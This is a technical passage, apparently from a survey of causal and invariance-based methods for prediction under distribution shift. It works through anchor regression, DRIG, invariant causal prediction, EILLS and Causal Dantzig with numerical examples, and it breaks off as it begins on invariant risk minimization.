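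Jiang and Veitch make nearly the same assumptions and explain why these allow invariant predictors other than the causal one. If only the hidden common cause can vary, fewer environments are possible, so more predictors are invariant across all of them. In their synthetic test, one feature agreed with a two-valued label 75 per cent of the time in every environment. Another agreed 95 and 70 per cent of the time in the two training environments but only 10 per cent in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 10 per cent accuracy in the test environment and their method 75 per cent, while a constant prediction would get 50. Their method also learns the unstable feature separately, requiring the stable and unstable parts to be unrelated among cases with the same label. After ten labelled examples from the test environment, the method had learned to use the unstable feature in reverse and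 reached 89 per cent.

Unlabelled data from the new clinic can help to find the stable part, but choosing weights so that the average prediction is the same in the old and new data is risky if the label's distribution may also change. For linear models with shifted means, Chen and Bühlmann prove that this method has a low error if all features are effects and the label's distribution stays the same. Suppose there are two symptoms, each equal to the label plus noise, and the new clinic's instrument shifts the second. Matching the averages correctly forces the weight on the second symptom to zero. But if the label's average shifts instead and both symptoms follow it, matching forces the two weights to sum to zero, and the prediction contains only noise.

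Their alternative, conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), first uses several labelled environments to find a combination of features whose average, given the label, stays the same across them. This combination is a stand-in for the label. CIRM subtracts from every feature the part that the stand-in accounts for, then matches the averages of what remains. In the two-symptom example, the first symptom is the stand-in and only the difference between the symptoms has to match, so a shift in the label does not interfere with the matching.

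As the earlier example from Chen and Bühlmann showed, using effects of the label can protect a predictor against an intervention on the label, because the effects shift with it. Du and Xiang conclude that if the weights in the label's equation in a linear model may change arbitrarily, prediction is impossible unless the label has at least one child. If the weight of X1 on the label changes from 1 to −1 in the example with the effect X3, the causal predictor's error becomes 50, while the error of the rule that uses X1 and X3 becomes 1.2.

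### The case for using only the parents

A predictor based on the label's parents gives people no reason to manipulate the label's effects. Anyone who wants a better prediction has to change a cause, which changes the outcome too. Kühne and colleagues use American credit scoring to show what can happen when a predictor relies on effects instead. Companies charged applicants a fee to add them, in name only, to a stranger's well-kept credit card account. The account's good history then appeared on the applicant's credit record, though the applicant was no more likely to repay a loan. According to a study they cite, adding one such account moved 28 per cent of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment.

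This example supports removing a feature that people can fake, but the stable blanket also removes it. By definition, no permitted intervention acts on the effects that the blanket keeps. The objection is stronger when the predictor is published. Once people learn that an effect influences their premium or loan, they may start faking it even if nobody had reason to touch it during training, and training data cannot reveal this in advance.

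Using only the parents also requires less knowledge. The user must still identify the causes and rule out hidden confounding, but doesn't need to know which effects interventions will reach. To use the stable blanket, the user must judge whether interventions will disturb each effect it keeps, and whether new dependencies could arise. If technicians started choosing the scanner's setting based on the patient's cough, both the setting and the scan would become descendants of a disturbed effect, and only the parents would remain in the stable blanket.

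In the effect example, wrongly trusting X3 leads to the same error as trusting X2 did. If someone sets X3 to c, the error is 18.3 + 0.83c², against 10 for the causal predictor. Suppose the user thinks there is some chance that X3 will be fixed at 10, and otherwise expects no disturbance. Keeping X3 gives the lower expected error only if that chance is below about 9 per cent. If X3 might instead be fixed at 0, its training average, the limit is about 52 per cent. The chance of disturbance might be low enough for a scan score from a sealed machine, but probably would not be for a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves if their insurance premium depended on the answers.

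## Choosing a predictor when interventions are limited in size

The causal predictor guards against interventions of any size, which sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily if the effect-like features will change only a little. Suppose that in the effect example the weight a of the label on X2 stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The error of least squares is then at most 5.9, at a = 0.5, while the causal predictor's error is always 10. A compromise with weights of 0.46 on X1 and 0.77 on X2 keeps the error below 4.7 over the whole range, but its training error is 1.7, compared with 0.91 for least squares.

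Finding those weights required knowing all the equations. In practice, the user has to learn from data which way the features tend to move and judge how much further they might move.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, do this for shifts in averages. An anchor A is a recorded variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital, the day or the laboratory batch. Only the fitting uses it, so new cases don't need one. With all variables centred, the model is

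(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + noise + MA,

where the matrix B contains the structural weights and M says how far the anchor shifts each variable. Unlike an instrument, such as the price of cigarettes in the example of confounded smoking, an anchor may act on the label or the hidden confounder directly.

Write r = Y − wᵀX for the residual of a linear rule, and P_A r for the best linear prediction of r from the anchor. If the anchor is a set of hospital indicators, P_A r is the average residual in the patient's hospital. What remains, r − P_A r, is uncorrelated with the anchor, so the risk splits into two parts:

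E[r²] = E[(r − P_A r)²] + E[(P_A r)²].

Anchor regression gives the second part its own weight κ ≥ 0 and minimizes

E[(r − P_A r)²] + κE[(P_A r)²].

The objective is the ordinary risk plus a penalty of (κ − 1)E[(P_A r)²]. The original paper writes γ instead of κ for this weight, but here γ already stands for the causal weights. This κ is unrelated to the earlier κ, which measured the precision of the effects.

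- At κ = 0, the part that the anchor explains does not count. This amounts to "partialling out", which means subtracting from the features and the label whatever the anchor predicts, then running least squares on the remainders.
- At κ = 1, the penalty vanishes and the result is least squares on the pooled data.
- As κ goes to infinity, the rule must make the anchor-explained part as small as possible. This gives two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variables estimator. If several rules reduce that part to zero, the limit is the one with the lowest training error.

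The rule is easy to compute with least squares. One multiplies the anchor-explained parts of the features and the label by √κ, adds the unchanged remainders, and runs the regression on the sums. The p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid.

### Why the penalty equals a worst case

Now replace the anchor's contribution MA by a fixed vector of shifts v. Because every equation is linear, the residual of a given rule is cᵀ(noise + v) for some vector c that depends on the rule. In training, v was MA, so cᵀMA is P_A r and cᵀnoise is r − P_A r. The risk under the new shift is therefore

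E[(r − P_A r)²] + (cᵀv)².

With a single anchor of variance 1, consider all shifts v = tM with t² ≤ κ. The largest value of (cᵀv)² is κ(cᵀM)², which equals κE[(P_A r)²]. The objective of anchor regression is thus exactly the worst-case risk over these shifts. With several anchors, the theorem covers every v for which

κM E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ − vvᵀ

is positive semidefinite. In plain terms, new shifts may be up to √κ times as large as the typical shift in training, but only in directions in which the training data also shifted.

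The method is less cautious than a general-purpose safeguard because it protects only against shifts in certain directions. A common alternative protects against all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, but as *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out, that describes the size of a shift without modelling how it arises. Ridge regression is a simple case. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that its penalty, κ times the sum of squared weights, equals the largest increase in mean squared error that independent measurement errors of variance up to κ in every feature can cause. In the confounder example with κ = 10, ridge regression would cut the weight on X1 from 1 to 0.09, even though the interventions don't make X1 a less reliable predictor.

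### A worked example

Let an anchor of variance 1, such as the calibration of the laboratory instrument, shift the marker in the confounder example:

Y := X1 + H + ε, X2 := A + H + ζ.

The residual is (1 − w1)X1 + (1 − w2)H + ε − w2ζ − w2A, and only the last term depends on the anchor. The best w1 is 1 for every κ, which leaves

(1 − w2)² + 1 + w2² + κw2² = 2 − 2w2 + (2 + κ)w2².

The minimum is at w2 = 1/(2 + κ), and the guaranteed risk is 2 − 1/(2 + κ). The table compares four rules when the instrument reads t units too high.

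| Rule | Weight on X2 | Error at t = 0 | Largest error for t² ≤ 10 | Error at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (κ = 0) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 26.5 |
| Least squares (κ = 1) | 0.33 | 1.56 | 2.67 | 12.7 |
| Anchor regression, κ = 10 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.92 | 2.5 |
| Causal predictor (κ = ∞) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Anchor regression has the smallest worst-case risk for shifts of up to about 3.2 units, but it beats the causal predictor by only 4 per cent. The gain is larger when the effect-like feature is more informative. If the anchor shifts the cough in the effect example, so that X2 := Y + A + ζ, anchor regression gives X2 a weight of 10/(11 + κ). For κ = 10 its worst-case risk is 5.2, compared with 7.9 for least squares and 10 for the causal predictor.

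Anchor regression also works when a confounder affects the cause. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, X := A + H + ε_X and Y := X + 2H + ε_Y, where the anchor and all the noise terms have variance 1. The weight on X is (κ + 4)/(κ + 2), which falls from 2 at κ = 0 to 1.67 for least squares (κ = 1) and approaches the causal weight of 1 as κ grows. If X shifts by 1.8 units, the error is 6.2 for κ = 0, 4.7 for least squares, 5.0 for the causal weight and 4.3 for anchor regression with κ = 5.

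### When the anchor reaches the confounder or the label

Suppose the anchor shifts the infection instead of the instrument, as it might if the towns differ in how common the infection is:

H := A + N_H, X2 := H + ζ.

The best weight on X2 is now (1 + κ)/(2 + κ), which rises towards 1 as κ grows. The marker moves with the infection, so a rule that relies on it can follow the shift. For κ = 10, the worst-case risk is again 1.92 with the best weight and 2.67 with least squares, but it is 12 with the causal predictor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot a similar case, in which the causal weight does worse than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift in the hidden confounder.

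If the anchor acts on the label directly, the result depends on whether some feature changes too. With Y := X1 + A + ε and X2 := Y + ζ, the cough changes with the disease, and a large κ moves all the weight to the cough. With Y := X1 + A + H + ε and X2 := H + ζ, no feature depends on the anchor. The penalty is then κ − 1 whatever the weights, so anchor regression cannot reduce it, and the worst-case risk grows without limit as κ does. A user can detect this problem by checking whether any rule makes the residual uncorrelated with the anchor, a requirement that Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the projectability condition.

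With such anchors, the limit for large κ is no longer guaranteed to be the causal predictor. We cannot tell from the fitted weights whether the anchor shifted the instrument or the infection. This does not matter for prediction as long as new shifts arise in the same way as the old ones, but it matters a great deal if the training towns differed in infection rates and the next town differs in its instrument.

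### Changes in noise variance

When environments are the anchors, anchor regression accounts only for differences in their averages. Suppose the confounder example holds in two towns with equal numbers of patients, except that a cheaper test in the second town adds noise of variance 2 to the marker. Average residuals are zero in both towns, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the least-squares weight of 1/3 for every positive κ.

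Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use changes in variance as well. Their method is called DRIG, for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It treats one environment as the reference, centres all data on the reference averages, and minimizes

R₀(w) + κ Σ ω_e [R_e(w) − R₀(w)],

where the ω_e are shares that add up to 1. At κ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment, and at κ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. Larger values penalize a rule for having a higher risk elsewhere than in the reference environment.

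The risks in the two towns differ by 2w2², and half of this difference enters the sum. DRIG therefore minimizes 2 − 2w2 + (2 + κ)w2², as in the worked example, and gives the same weight, 1/(2 + κ). Its guarantee covers any mixture of shift and added noise in the marker whose mean square is at most κ.

The general theorem resembles the one for anchor regression. Each environment adds a random vector to the equations, with mean μ_e and covariance matrix S_e, independent of the original noise. DRIG minimizes the worst-case risk over all new additions v whose second-moment matrix E[vvᵀ] does not exceed

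S₀ + κ Σ ω_e (S_e − S₀ + μ_eμ_eᵀ).

The environments must on average vary at least as much as the reference. When they differ only in their averages, the two methods have the same objective.

Using variances matters most when there are few environments. With two environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two directions, however many features there are, while DRIG can cover every direction if the noise changed in all of them. Berarducci and colleagues simulate a cause and an effect of the label, shifting the cause in one environment and the effect in the other. An environment indicator imposes only one condition, equal average residuals, which cannot determine two weights, so anchor regression misses the causal predictor even for very large κ. Their method also compares second moments, and it approaches the causal predictor.

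That method needs no reference environment. It replaces the difference in risk with a convex version and gives a guarantee on the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second moments stay within a stated bound. For large κ, it favors weights that give each feature the same covariance with the residual in both environments. The causal weights have this property if interventions only add shifts or noise to the features, but not if the weight a changes. With a = 0.5 and a = 1.5 in the two training environments of the effect example, the covariance of X2 with the causal residual is 5 in one and 15 in the other. As κ grows, the method's weights then approach 2 on X1 and 0 on X2, which gives an error of 20 in every environment, twice the causal predictor's. DRIG's theorem does not cover changes in a either, so neither method solves the problem at the start of this section.

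### Nonlinear relations

In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) extend DRIG to features that relate to the label nonlinearly. They assume that an unknown function of the features makes the system linear, and that interventions add to the transformed features and the label. They learn this function with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. They then use DRIG to fit a linear rule to the compressed features.

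The autoencoder only needs to recover the function up to rescaling, rotation and shifts, because a linear rule can undo those changes. Under this condition, the DRIG objective is again exactly a worst-case risk. If the noise and the interventions also have elliptical distributions, such as the Gaussian, and the average intervention affects the label only through the transformed features, the resulting rule has the smallest worst-case risk of all functions with finite mean square, not just linear ones. In a simulation that broke the elliptical assumption, the method did not perform noticeably worse. It is harder to check that the linear system exists and that the autoencoder has found it.

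*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) applies the anchor penalty to boosted decision trees. This method has no comparable guarantee, but trees predict constant values outside the range of the training data, so their predictions cannot grow without limit as those of a linear rule can.

### Choosing κ

In principle, the sizes of the shifts determine κ. If the instrument's error had a standard deviation of 1 unit in training and could reach 3 units in a new town, κ should be 9. But the scale depends on the method. Berarducci and colleagues put pooled least squares at 0, which corresponds to 1 in the other two methods.

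The worked example shows what a wrong guess costs. If the user sets κ but squared shifts actually go up to τ, the worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable one by

(τ − κ)² / [(2 + τ)(2 + κ)²].

Choosing κ = 10 when the truth is 100 raises the prediction error by 0.55, while choosing 100 when the truth is 10 raises it by 0.06. In the effect example with a shifted cough, the same two mistakes raise it by 16.5 and 3.1. Setting κ too low is more dangerous because the added error has no upper limit as τ grows, whereas setting it too high never adds more error than using the causal predictor would. Even so, in the worked example, a rule tuned to κ beats the causal predictor until the squared shift exceeds 2κ + 2, which is 22 for κ = 10.

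Users who cannot guess the shifts may find it easier to say how often they will accept a large error. If the features, label and anchor are jointly Gaussian, the predictor fitted with a given κ minimizes a particular quantile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. To minimize the 95 per cent quantile, κ should be 3.84, which is the 95 per cent quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested this by predicting 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, with the day as the anchor. The formula gives a κ of 2.7 for the 90 per cent quantile. The best value on held-out days was about 2, which lowered that quantile by 10 per cent compared with least squares. For data that are not Gaussian, they recommend holding out whole days or hospitals for cross-validation and choosing the κ with the smallest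 error quantile on them.

Cross-validation can only test predictors on shifts like those in the training data. Londschien and colleagues predicted organ failure and related blood values for 400,000 intensive-care patients in nine databases. Leaving out one database at a time usually selected a κ between 1 and 4. That was reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three most dissimilar ones, which needed robustness most and included a Chinese children's hospital. Choosing κ by the worst hospital instead of the average did not look promising either, because some hospitals' patients are harder to predict. Prior knowledge of the shifts was also hard to use, because linear models with many features also need ordinary regularization, and making that ten times stronger made the best κ about ten times smaller. With a well-chosen κ, squared error typically fell by 1 to 3 per cent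 in the databases that benefited.

Berarducci and colleagues instead select the κ that minimises the held-out value of their penalty. This value is smallest at the fully robust limit, so with enough data the criterion favours a large κ even if future shifts will be small. The selected κ mainly reflects whether the sample is large enough to estimate that limit. On measurements of gene activity in single cells, the selected κ was 1.93 with about 12,600 training cells, and least squares had lower error than the robust predictor in 75 per cent of 417 new environments. With 100 cells from each of the two training environments, the selected κ was 0.28, and least squares had lower error in only 23 per cent. The 75 per cent figure overstates the robust predictor's disadvantage, because most of the differences were small and the robust predictor had larger gains in a minority of environments. The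 share of environments with lower error is also a poor measure of a method that targets the worst case. Sola and colleagues used data from the same experiment and found that performance levelled off once κ passed 10, so the exact value mattered little beyond that point.

If κ = 0 and κ = ∞ give the same rule, every κ in between gives that rule too. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this anchor stability. When the projectability condition also holds, the rule has the same risk under every shift the anchor could produce.

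Data from the new environment can reduce the guesswork in choosing a predictor. Shen and colleagues propose a version of DRIG that uses many unlabelled cases and a few labelled ones from that environment to set a separate strength for each feature. In a simulation with 20 features and 50 labelled cases, this version had a much lower error than least squares fitted to the labelled cases.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025) do not use κ in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*. They regard protection against a worst case as too conservative when unlabelled cases from the new environment are available. Their method separately estimates the causal weights and how the features vary with the hidden part of the label, then adjusts the second component to the new features. In the worked example, the shift t can be calculated from the average marker reading in the new town, and the rule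 X1 + (X2 − t)/2 has an error of 1.5 however large t is, which is lower than the error of every rule in the table after any sizeable shift. But the method assumes that the average of the hidden part has not changed, which cannot be checked from unlabelled readings. If the marker is higher because the infection has become more common, subtracting t removes the evidence of that increase, and the error is 1.5 + t².

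## Finding invariant features by testing

Anchor regression and DRIG give a compromise between least squares and the causal predictor without identifying which features are causes. Suppose nobody at the clinic knows which features are causes, but its records show which of several hospitals each patient attended. If severity depends on its causes in the same way everywhere, the regression of severity on those causes is the same in every hospital, while most other regressions differ. One can therefore look for causes by testing which regressions are the same in every hospital.

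### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, made this idea into an algorithm. They assume that some set S* of features satisfies

Y = γᵀX_S* + noise,

where the noise is independent of the features in S* and has the same distribution in every environment. Everything else about the features may vary. In a linear SCM, the label's parents form such a set if no intervention acts on the label and no hidden variable affects both the label and its parents.

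1. Choose an error level α, such as 5 per cent.
2. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the regression of the label on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments.
3. Accept every subset that the test does not reject.
4. Return the features that belong to all the accepted subsets.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the second step. The first fits the regression on all environments but one, predicts the remaining environment, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals between environments.

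Write Ŝ for the returned set. The guarantee is that

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the true set S* is invariant, so the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the intersection of all accepted subsets lies inside S*. The guarantee therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets tested, and the user needn't know which variables the interventions changed. The user can also create environments by splitting the data on a recorded variable, such as the year of admission, but the guarantee fails if the label affects that variable, as it would if patients were split by the severity of their cough.

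### Why the answer is often empty

The method often returns an empty answer, which always satisfies the guarantee. In the effect example, Y := X1 + ε and X2 := aY + ζ, let the variance of ε be 10 in every environment. In one case, two environments differ only in the variance of X1, which is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. In the other case, they differ only in a, which is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. With unlimited data, the results are as follows.

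| Subset | Only Var(X1) changes | Only a changes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | rejected | accepted |
| X1 | accepted | accepted |
| X2 | rejected | rejected |
| X1 and X2 | accepted | rejected |
| **Returned** | X1 | nothing |

When X1 varies more, so does the label, and the test rejects the empty subset. The test still accepts the regression on both features, because a change in X1 alone is covariate shift. The two accepted subsets share only X1, which is the right answer. When only a changes, the label has the same distribution in both environments, so the test accepts the empty subset and the intersection is empty regardless of which other subsets it accepts. Intervening on an effect can rule out that effect as a cause, but it can't show that any other feature is a cause.

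Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear Gaussian models with unlimited data, the method finds all the parents if every feature has an environment in which an intervention changes that feature alone. But if every other parent has an arrow into one particular parent, a single intervention on that parent is enough for almost all values of the weights.

A weak test can also lead to an empty answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Y = X1 + ε and X2 is a noisy copy of X1. The variance of X1 is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while the variance of the copying noise is 4 in the first and 1 in the second. X2 is not invariant, because the slope of Y on X2 is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. But the pooled slope is 0.5, and the residuals from it have the same variance in both environments, so the faster test accepts X2. It also accepts X1 alone,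 and therefore returns nothing. The slower test would detect the difference, because it predicts one environment with the other's slope.

Peters and colleagues simulated 100 random designs with 1,000 data sets each. Their method selected a false cause in at most about 5 per cent of the data sets in every design, while every other method's error rate reached 40 per cent or more. It was less successful at finding the complete set of causes, doing best in 23 designs, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that infers the direction of causation from non-Gaussian noise.

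### When the label's noise changes

Arjovsky and colleagues use two environments. X1 and the label's noise each have variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, and a = 1 in both. This setup gives four regressions to compare.

| Subset | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Residual variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 20 and 40 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
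| X2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X1 has a coefficient that stays the same. But its residual is the label's noise, whose variance doubles, so a test that requires the same residual distribution rejects the true cause. With unlimited data, the test rejects all four subsets, and the method returns nothing.

The result is worse with a smaller sample of 1,000 observations per environment. The faster test easily detects a doubled variance, so it rejects the empty subset and X1. For the two subsets that contain X2, the residual variances under the pooled fit differ by only about 2 and 4 per cent, which is less than the sampling error of 6 per cent. The test therefore usually accepts both, and the method then returns X2, an effect, as a cause at a nominal confidence of 95 per cent. The theorem doesn't rule out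 this error because it assumes constant noise, which is false here, but the user can't detect the error from the output.

If the label's mechanism changes in only a few of many environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any subset that is invariant in all but a stated number of them. This does not help when there are only two environments. Testing only the coefficients does not help either. The empty subset has no coefficients that could change, so it always passes if the label's average is constant across environments, and the intersection of the accepted subsets is then empty.

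### Choosing the most predictive invariant subset

One can also keep the accepted subset that predicts best, instead of intersecting all the accepted subsets. If the test checks only coefficients, this selects X1 in Arjovsky and colleagues' environments. It also selects X1 when only a changes, where the intersection was empty.

However, when only the variance of X1 changes, the most predictive invariant subset is X1 and X2 together. This subset is wrong as a list of causes, but it is a sensible choice for prediction as long as X2 remains undisturbed, because it is then the stable blanket.

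The intersection, by contrast, may not be a usable predictor. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the label has two causes, X1 and X3, and X2 is a cause of X3. No intervention disturbs the link from X2 to X3, so X2 can replace X3 in the regression. Every invariant subset then contains X1 with either X2 or X3, so the intersection is X1 alone. X1 is a true cause, but the regression on X1 alone is not invariant. In their simulations of this design, methods that take the intersection made few false discoveries but seldom returned an invariant set. Methods that look for one invariant set found one more often but made more false discoveries.

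Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, combine prediction and invariance in one objective. Their estimator, EILLS, minimizes

Σ_e R_e(w) + λ Σ_{j: w_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E_e[(Y − wᵀX)X_j])².

The first sum is the total risk. The second adds a penalty whenever a feature that the rule uses is correlated with the rule's residual in some environment. This penalty is zero exactly when the weights are the least-squares weights for the chosen features in every environment. Unused features add nothing to the penalty, so the causal predictor has no penalty even if an effect of the label is correlated with the predictor's residual.

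EILLS assumes that the mean of the label given its causes is linear and the same in every environment, but the variance of the noise may change. The environments must also differ enough that, if a subset contains a feature correlated with the causal predictor's residual in the pooled data, the subset's least-squares coefficients differ between at least two environments. Fan and colleagues prove that the causal predictor is then the only minimizer for large enough λ.

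The λ required can be very large. In Arjovsky and colleagues' environments, the causal predictor has an objective value of 10 + 20 = 30, with no penalty. The best rule that uses both features has a value of about 1.9 + 0.18λ. Its penalty is small because the two environments are so alike that the rule is nearly invariant. EILLS therefore uses the effect until λ reaches about 160.

Coefficients can also agree by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues let the label and its cause contribute noise of variance 1 each, and reduce a from 1 to 0.5 and the variance of ζ from 2 to 1.5. The slope of the label on its effect is 0.5 in both environments, but the residual variance rises from 1 to 1.5. In a simulation close to this case, with 500 observations per environment, EILLS often kept the effect. Comparing the residuals as well as the coefficients would reveal the difference between environments. This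 test is suitable only if the label's noise is known to be stable, because it rejects the true cause when that noise changes.

### When a confounder also affects the causes

All these methods rely on regression, so they can fail when a hidden variable affects both a cause and the label. In the earlier example of unrecorded hardship,

X1 := H + ν, Y := X1 + H + ε,

the slope of severity on smoking changes with the variance of ν, so the test rejects smoking.

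Peters and colleagues propose a weaker condition for such cases. Some weights w on the subset must give Y − wᵀX the same distribution in every environment, but this residual may be correlated with the features. Here Y − X1 = H + ε, which has variance 2 whatever happens to smoking. The guarantee against false causes still holds, by the same proof. But regression no longer gives the weights, so one has to try a grid of values that grows exponentially with the number of features.

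The test can also leave more than one possible weight. If the second environment assigns smoking at random with variance 3, the residual variance is the same in both environments for a weight of either 1 or −1. With Gaussian data, the method can then identify smoking as a cause without showing whether it harms or protects. A third environment could determine which.

Causal Dantzig, which Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2019, avoids the grid. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method requires the covariances between the features and the residual to be equal across environments, whereas least squares makes them zero. For two environments A and B, this means

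ρ_A − Σ_A w = ρ_B − Σ_B w,

and therefore

w = (Σ_A − Σ_B)⁻¹(ρ_A − ρ_B).

When the variance of ν rises from 1 to 3, the variance of smoking rises from 2 to 4 and its covariance with severity rises from 3 to 5. The estimated weight is (5 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1, which is the causal weight.

This works because the added noise is independent of everything that affects severity other than through smoking. It makes smoking more variable without changing the covariance between smoking and hardship. The features may include effects of the label, as long as the interventions only add noise to them too. The whole system must be linear with constant weights, and nothing may disturb the label's own noise or the hidden variables. The environments must also differ enough for Σ_A − Σ_B to be invertible.

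Other interventions can make the method's estimates badly wrong. Assigning smoking at random with variance 4 removes its link with hardship, and the estimate becomes (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. Causal Dantzig halves the estimated effect when it compares this randomized experiment with the original data, even though such an experiment would normally be the best evidence available. In Arjovsky and colleagues' environments, where the label's noise changes, the formula gives a weight of 0 to the cause and 1 to the effect.

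Hidden variables do not always cause this problem, and *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) separates the harmless cases from the harmful ones. If smoking damages the lungs through tar deposits that nobody measures, leaving out the tar makes smoking a direct cause. The distribution of severity given its observed causes stays invariant, provided no intervention acts on the tar. A hidden variable is also harmless if it affects both the label and a feature that does not cause the label, as the infection behind the marker does. If the hidden variable affects both the label and one of the label's observed causes, only the weaker condition on the residual's distribution holds, and Borriero and colleagues then assume that instruments are available to identify the effects.

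For the harmless cases, the method regresses the label on each subset of features, tests whether the residual variances are equal across environments, and chooses among the accepted subsets by a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes size. In 50 simulated runs with two labels, eight observed features, three hidden variables and two environments, it found the correct parents 92 per cent of the time. Because it chooses by fit, it can still mistake an undisturbed effect for a cause. For instance, it would choose X1 and X2 in the effect example if only Var(X1) changed.

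### The cost of searching

With p features there are 2^p subsets, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Peters and colleagues start with the smallest subsets and stop as soon as the accepted ones share no feature, so the search is short mainly when the method identifies no causes. To shorten other searches, the user can limit the number of causes or preselect features with an ordinary regression method. For data on 6,170 yeast genes, they preselected ten candidates per gene and tested subsets of at most three, which leaves 176 subsets for each gene.

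Probably no algorithm can find invariant subsets quickly in every case. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty subset of features has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in two environments, even when the covariances are known exactly. They translate each logical formula into a pair of covariance matrices, so that finding an invariant subset amounts to finding values that make the formula true. A method that is fast in every case would therefore imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard even when the environments differ enough to identify the causal weights.

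Choosing a small set of useful predictors for ordinary regression also involves searching over subsets, but the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, predicts well without solving that search exactly. Gu and colleagues prove that finding invariant features has no such shortcut in general, because guaranteeing even a reasonable prediction error is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, so some methods may still be fast on easier problems.

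Their own proposal adds a lasso penalty to the pooled risk and penalizes a feature more heavily if including it makes predictions vary more between environments. A parameter k limits the amount of computation. A small k is enough to find the causal predictor if the relations among the features have a suitable low-dimensional structure. With k equal to the number of features, the method needs only the assumptions of EILLS, but it then requires much more computation. Increasing the penalty moves the fitted predictor continuously from pooled least squares to the causal predictor, much as κ does in anchor regression.

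FAIR, by Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan, extends EILLS to nonlinear relations with neural networks. It replaces the search over subsets with gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Zhang and colleagues ran FAIR on measurements from a light tunnel with 11 features, five of them causes. It found none of the causes after 10,000 steps and more than 1,000 seconds, possibly because the optimization had not converged. The test is not conclusive because Zhang and colleagues developed a rival method, but it shows that the lack of a guarantee matters in practice.

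Zhang and colleagues keep the exact search and make it more efficient. They score each subset by how much its coefficients and residual variances differ between environments:

Σ_{e<f} ω_ef [‖w_e − w_f‖² + ρ(v_e − v_f)²],

where w_e and v_e are the least-squares weights and residual variance in environment e, the ω_ef are shares that add up to 1, and the number ρ sets the importance of equal variances. They then minimize the pooled risk plus multiples of this score and of the number of features. With ρ = 0 the score compares coefficients alone, as EILLS does, and the cause in Arjovsky and colleagues' environments passes.

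A yes-or-no variable for each feature records whether the subset contains it. The residual variance looks like an obstacle, since it is quadratic in the weights and its squared difference would be of fourth degree. But least-squares weights satisfy Σ_e w_e = ρ_e, where Σ_e and ρ_e are the covariances in environment e, so the variance reduces to

v_e = E_e[Y²] − w_eᵀρ_e,

which is linear in the weights. If the yes-or-no variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a convex one that a computer solves quickly, and its solution gives a lower bound on the cost. The solver can discard a whole group of subsets when their lower bound exceeds the cost of the best subset found so far. If the user stops it early, the remaining gap shows how far the current answer could be from the best one.

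They solved problems with 20 features to proven optimality, and the share of runs that recovered exactly the right causes approached 100 per cent as the sample size grew. The exact solver's running time rises rapidly with the number of features, so for larger problems they add or remove one feature at a time until nothing improves, which does not prove that the result is optimal. In a comparison using ten environments of 500 observations each, this shortcut recovered the causes more accurately than its competitors as the number of features grew, and it was the fastest method below 50 features. Invariant causal prediction and EILLS could search only 10 and 15 preselected features respectively, so they could not find all the causes when there were more than that.

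The same score gives a faster version of the intersection. For each feature, the solver finds the most invariant subset that excludes it. If even that subset varies too much between environments, the feature must belong to every invariant subset and is therefore a cause. This takes one test per feature instead of one per subset, but the guarantee against false causes holds only for large samples. With 10 features, of which four or five were causes, the procedure kept its error rate below 5 per cent and found more of the causes than invariant causal prediction did.

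## Learning an invariant predictor with a penalty or a game

Searching over subsets of features is slow when there are many, and it cannot find the causal predictor when each recorded feature mixes causes with effects. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches over transformations of the features instead.

### The two-level problem

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the features into new variables, and a rule w predicts the label from them. The aim is to minimize

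Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

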